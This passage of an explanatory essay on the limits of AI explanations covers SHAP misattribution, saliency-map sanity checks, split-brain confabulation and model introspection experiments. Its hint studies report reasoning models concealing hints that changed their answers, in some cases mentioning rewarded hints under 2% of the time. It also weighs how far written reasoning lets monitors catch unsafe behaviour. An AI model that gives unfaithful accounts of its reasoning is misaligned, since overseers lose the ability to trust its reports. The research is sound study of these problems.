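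For *MonperrusBench* (2026), the computer scientist Monperrus asked 29 models about his own biography, so he could check every answer. This is useful for studying partly familiar names, because the models may recognise an academic without having learned the details of his career. Monperrus also tested whether language models could find the known errors in such answers. The best F1 score was 0.93, where 1 means finding every error with no false alarms.

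The most detailed recent results come from BullshitBench, which Peter Gostev created to test how models respond to questions based on nonsense. According to Arena, a company that compares AI models, Gostev tested more than 80 models from 16 providers. Three language models grade each answer as clear pushback, a partial challenge or acceptance of the nonsense. The three graders agree about 80% of the time.

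*BullshitBench v2*, the benchmark's own page, reported in May 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chat model clearly pushed back on 34 of the second version's 100 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted the false premise in 27. It did worse on the first version's 55 general questions, clearly pushing back on 8, partly challenging 20 and accepting 27. So even a model from 2026 accepted about a quarter of the false premises in the second version and about half in the first. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which these figures don't cover.

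The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models from every company accepted nonsense prompts at least half the time. Towards the end of that year, new versions of Claude Sonnet and then Claude Opus began to push back more than 70% of the time.

Part of this difference may be a matter of style. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, an independent analysis of 8,000 answers, found that the benchmark strongly rewards a clear refusal to engage with the question. An answer that identifies the false premise but then tries to help with what the user might have meant could receive a lower grade. The 34% for GPT-5.5 therefore measures how often it clearly rejected a false premise, and it may have noticed more. The 27 answers graded as accepted nonsense are more worrying, because a user would have received no clear warning.

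These scores also don't show why a model accepts an invented term. The model may lack a feature for unfamiliar terms, it may have one that a familiar-looking part of the term suppresses, or its training may have favoured helpful answers over objections. Repeating the experiments on known and unknown names with the benchmark's questions would help separate these causes, at least in models whose internal features researchers can inspect.

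## How such errors are explained after the fact

Asking a language model why it accepted an invented term may not reveal the cause. If the model explains the error using the same representation that produced it, it cannot name the missing concept. It instead attributes the error to concepts it does have, which can make the error look reasoned.

The robot arm's software, for example, could explain the lower path by reporting that the woman's push raised the weight on table distance from 0.5 to 0.7. The report would be accurate, and an engineer who read it would probably conclude that she wanted the cup lower. But it would omit the extra 30 cm she put between the arm and her body, because the calculation never included them.

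Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, make a similar argument about neural networks. If the encoder does not respond to some part of the input, no later step can respond to it either, so a faithful explanation must give that part almost no credit. The explanation then looks the same whether the part is irrelevant or the network should have used it. A partial loss is even harder to notice. An encoder that keeps only M² still responds to M, so an explanation tool may give M plenty of credit even though the sign of M is lost.

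### Credits that have to add up

Many explanation tools divide a prediction among the input features. Game theorists devised Shapley values to divide a team's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used tool that applies Shapley values to features. SHAP starts with no feature values, adds them one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. These changes can depend on the order, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders.

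Suppose a model uses two features, A and B. It predicts 0 with neither, 10 with only A, 20 with only B and 50 with both. Adding A first raises the prediction by 10, and then adding B raises it by 40. In the other order, B raises it by 20 and A by 30. Each feature's credit is the average of what it adds in the two orders, which is (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 for A and (40 + 20) / 2 = 30 for B.

The credits always satisfy

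prediction = baseline + credit₁ + credit₂ + …,

where the baseline is usually the model's average prediction. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one set of credits obeys this rule together with two others. An absent feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when its contribution to the prediction grows. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof leaves open how to calculate a prediction with some features left out, and that this choice affects the credits.

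A hypothetical model predicts the damage from house fires. The actual damage rises by $20,000 for each room on fire when help arrives and by $500 for each year of the building's age, and each fire engine prevents $5,000 of damage. The fire service sends one engine for every two burning rooms. The data include the number of engines and the building's age, but not the number of burning rooms. Age is unrelated to the number of burning rooms. Because each engine in the data corresponds to two burning rooms, the model learns that an engine adds 2 × $20,000 − $5,000 = $35,000 of damage.

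For a linear model with unrelated features, each feature's SHAP credit is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. Suppose the average fire involves two engines and a 40-year-old house, for which the model predicts $90,000 of damage. For a fire with four engines and a 60-year-old house, it predicts $170,000. The table compares SHAP's account of the extra $80,000 with the true one.

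| Factor | SHAP credit | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| Burning rooms (8 instead of 4) | Not in the data | +$80,000 |
| Fire engines (4 instead of 2) | +$70,000 | −$10,000 |
| Age of the house (60 years instead of 40) | +$10,000 | +$10,000 |
| Total | +$80,000 | +$80,000 |

The credits add up to the whole difference, leaving no remainder to suggest a missing cause. The predictions also remain correct as long as the fire service keeps to its rule. But a city that sent fewer engines because of this explanation would suffer more damage. The same misattribution occurred in the pneumonia models, where the benefit of intensive care was credited to asthma.

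In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers who could renew a subscription. They gave a model eight features but withheld how much each customer needed the product. According to SHAP, customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and running into one made it slightly less likely. But customers who needed the product more reported more bugs and renewed more often. Discounts slightly increased renewal, but they appeared to reduce it because customers who needed the product less received larger ones.

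A model can assign importance to the wrong feature even when the real causes are measured. Advertising had no effect on renewals, but the model assigned it importance because it was closely related to two features that did. Dillon and colleagues corrected this with a statistical method that adjusts for measured causes. The same method failed for discounts because it could not adjust for a need that was not in the data. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) find that misleading associations can distort Shapley values even in simple two-feature problems. They argue that measuring a feature's importance requires knowing what causes what.

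The fire model predicts more damage when there are more engines, so SHAP's credits can be accurate about the model. The mistake is to read them as an explanation of fire damage.

### Heat maps of networks that know nothing

Explanation tools for images often produce a heat map highlighting the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and made a new map at each stage. By the end, none of the learned weights remained, so a map that explained the network's decisions should have changed a great deal.

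The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM barely changed when researchers randomised the network's layers. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without any training. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test because their maps did change. Two other methods gave mixed results. A bird's outline remained visible in their maps after the researchers had randomised several groups of layers, but the parts marked as counting for or against the label had changed.

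In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

Later researchers questioned how much these tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. Binder and colleagues showed that maps of pure noise would do very well on the original test, because two noisy maps rarely resemble each other. They also found that randomising only the later layers leaves much of a network's activity in place, so even a faithful map should keep some of its structure. When they blurred the parts of a picture that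 each map ranked highest, Guided Backpropagation was better than plain gradients at identifying what the network relied on.

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) revised the test to reduce the effect of noise and compared ten methods. No method was consistently best, and they concluded that all ten performed poorly in absolute terms. These later papers keep the principle that an explanation should depend on the network, but they give good reasons not to rank methods by the original test.

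### A plausible map of a wrong answer

A heat map can depend on the network and still fail to expose its errors. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on misleading cues, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of children's hands. The heat maps highlighted the tag if someone already suspected it and examined X-rays that had one. But the maps also tended to highlight the tag for models that did not rely on it. Without tagged X-rays to examine, the maps gave no clear sign of a problem. Reliance on another cue, a blurred background, was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

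The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among people who had not heard about possible misleading cues, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds tested. The explanations may have made people more cautious, but did not lead them to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only when people knew about the possible cues and used a method that tests for concepts the user supplies, but that method cannot test for a concept nobody has thought of.

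*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may help detect unknown cues. But more recent evidence from hospitals is discouraging. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on the public X-ray collection used for the pneumothorax classifier. They tested both on X-rays from the same hospital, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions.

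For each decision, they measured how strongly the heat map concentrated on the chest. If errors came from relying on the wrong part of the image, the maps for wrong answers should have been less concentrated there. At the original hospital, this measure separated correct alarms from false ones with an AUC of 0.484 for one network and 0.524 for the other, close to chance. The networks' confidence did better, at 0.646 and 0.660. Adding the heat map measure to a detector based on confidence never raised its AUC by more than about 0.01. For one network, adding it made the detector worse in Hanoi because the correlation reversed. More concentrated maps had come with slightly more errors at the original hospital but came with fewer in Hanoi.

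These maps had passed the randomisation test. For one of the two networks, Chapagai and colleagues explain why a map adds so little. The network's last step averages the evidence over the picture, so the average value of the full map always equals the class's logit minus its bias. If the logit is 6 and the bias is 1, the average is 5, wherever the bright areas are. The map shows where the evidence lies but provides no independent check on whether it is good. If a classifier mistook a chest drain for a collapsed lung, its map would still highlight the right place, because the drain is in the chest too.

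*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) also reports a negative result for heat maps of AI-image detectors, but notes that several methods beat a random map on ordinary pictures of objects. The signs of a generated image are spread across its texture, so there may be no single place to highlight.

### Reasons in words

A language model's explanation of its answer may not describe how it reached that answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum at roughly 92, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

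The model had the concept of a sum and got the right answer. Its description of how it added probably came from the many human explanations of addition in its training text, but training had taught it to do the sum in another way. Vision-language models have a similar problem when they describe pictures they never received.

To measure how often explanations leave out a real influence, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and 498 multiple-choice questions ranging from school to graduate level. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. For example, one kind suggested that a person favoured a certain answer, and another placed the answer in the question's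 metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint.

The models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases. They mentioned hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time, and hints about a person's opinion 53.9%. How a model was trained predicted the rate better than its size did. Young also cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where a hint earned a reward, the models learned to use it but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

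The exact percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and their results hardly matched for hints about a person's opinion.

In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases from the same experiment and reports that the reasoning and the answer diverged in 55.4% of them. The rate was 92.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the model that acknowledged hints most often. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler possibility is that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. In either case, a user who reads only an answer that omits the hint will not learn about it.

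*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares the reasoning behind opposite answers that the same model gave to the same question under different conditions. The reasoning was 96% as similar as in pairs where the answer stayed the same. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed significantly along with its answer. If a model can reach either answer by nearly the same reasoning, that reasoning probably doesn't explain why it gave one answer rather than the other.

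In the hint experiments, the model could have named the influence because the hint was in the text it had read. A model that has no concept for an influence cannot name it, even if it reliably discloses the influences it does have concepts for.

### The chicken and the shovel

People also give confident reasons for their choices without knowing what caused them. The best-known example comes from the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's research on split-brain patients. Surgeons had cut the bundle of nerve fibres connecting the two halves of these patients' brains to treat severe epilepsy. In most people, the left half controls speech and the right hand, while the right half controls the left hand.

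*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes an experiment in which researchers showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had no information about the snow. When the researchers asked why he had chosen those pictures, he could have said he didn't know, but he began "Oh, that's simple" and matched the claw with the chicken. According to *Creative brains*, he then explained that the shovel was for cleaning the chicken coop. Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of whatever information it has.

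The explanation closely resembles the robot arm case in one respect, which is that it used only what was available to the part of the system that produced it, and the missing snow left no noticeable gap. Claude's account of addition is a better match, because in both cases the information that produced the answer existed elsewhere in the system.

The patient had the concept of snow. If someone had told him about the snowy scene, he could have understood at once why he chose the shovel, whereas the robot arm couldn't use such information until it had a new feature. The patient's choice was also correct, and only his explanation was wrong.

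Not every split-brain patient invents a reason. *Split-Brain* describes a patient, Joe, whose left hand drew a cowboy hat after the word "Texas" was shown to his right hemisphere. His comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it. The separation between the halves is also incomplete. *Visual integration across fixation* cites growing evidence that split-brain patients can detect and locate objects anywhere in their field of view, and can respond in words or with either hand. The shovel experiment shows that a sincere explanation can be invented, not that all human explanations are.

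### When a system's own account is useful

The reasoning a model writes before it answers can help produce the answer. In a long calculation, for example, the model can build on its earlier steps. Researchers test this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake and checking whether the answer changes. According to Young's review, Lanham and colleagues ran these tests on Claude models and found that the effect varied greatly from task to task. Another study in the review found that reasoning models acknowledged influences on their answers much more often than models without reasoning training.

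Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that people can use written reasoning to catch unsafe behaviour even if it does not reflect everything inside the model. I find this convincing when the reasoning mentions a hint, because someone monitoring the model then learns something. They cannot conclude that there was no hint just because the reasoning doesn't mention one.

Some experiments test more directly whether models have access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added the pattern of activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a Claude model's internal activity. They had told the model that someone might inject "thoughts" this way, and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought and named it correctly before it had written anything from which it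 could have guessed the concept.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) puts the success rate of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 at about 20%, with almost no false alarms when there was no injection. This suggests that the models have some access to their internal states, though it is unreliable. The original paper warns that other parts of the reports, such as a description of the thought as "overly intense", may be embellishment. Researchers found that open models can detect something unusual after an injection but name the wrong concept.

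Attempts to repeat the result on other models have had mixed success. In 2026, one researcher injected two concepts into Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and had no full success in 400 trials. Weak injections had no visible effect, and strong ones made the model name the concept in the middle of nonsense. The researcher used a compressed version of the model, which may have affected the outcome. *Latent Introspection* (2026) used a more sensitive measure, the probabilities the model gives to possible replies, and found signs of detection in a Qwen model and a smaller Llama model. But the Llama model's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9% after the researchers gave it a document about introspection.

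In these experiments, the researchers inject a concept that the model already has, so even perfect introspection of this kind would not reveal a concept the model lacks.

### How to find what an explanation leaves out

The most direct check is to change the suspected factor and watch the output. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2022 to determine which of their models relied on a hospital tag. They pasted the tag onto X-rays that a model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class associated with the tag. They treated a model as relying on the tag if more than 85% switched, and as unaffected if fewer than 10% did.

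One sign of a missing concept is that a system's output stays the same when only that concept's value changes. An engineer could seat the woman closer to the robot arm's path, but not in its way, and ask the software for a new plan. If the path stayed the same, the software would not be taking her distance into account, whatever explanation it produced. A probe could then help show whether the distance was absent from the representation or present but unused.

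To find out what causes an outcome in the world, researchers have to change the world, not just the model's input. Editing the number of engines in the fire model's data would only confirm that the model predicts more damage with more engines. If the fire service sent an extra engine to some fires at random, it would find that the extra engine reduced damage by $5,000. Dillon and colleagues recommend randomised experiments when the data omit an important cause, but such experiments are not always ethical, as the asthma case showed.

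Comparing matched cases can sometimes replace an experiment. In the simulation by Dillon and colleagues, if two customers have the same need for the product and are otherwise similar, the one with the larger discount is more likely to renew. For the fires, an analyst would compare houses with the same number of burning rooms but different numbers of engines, perhaps because an engine broke down on the way. But this works only if someone has recorded the missing factor or can still find it. An analyst who matched the fires by the age of the house would get the same wrong answer as before.

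Someone therefore has to suspect the right factor first, and the best person to ask is often someone who already has the concept. In the subscription example, Dillon and colleagues have analysts ask their business partners about the strange findings and learn from them that customers who value the product report more bugs. The SHAP credits help by showing a pattern odd enough to make people ask. Doctors likewise recognised that the asthma rule was dangerous.

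People can also settle on the wrong missing concept, as happened in some early accounts of the Tempe crash. An expert's suggestion is a good reason to run an experiment or compare matched cases, but it does not replace them.
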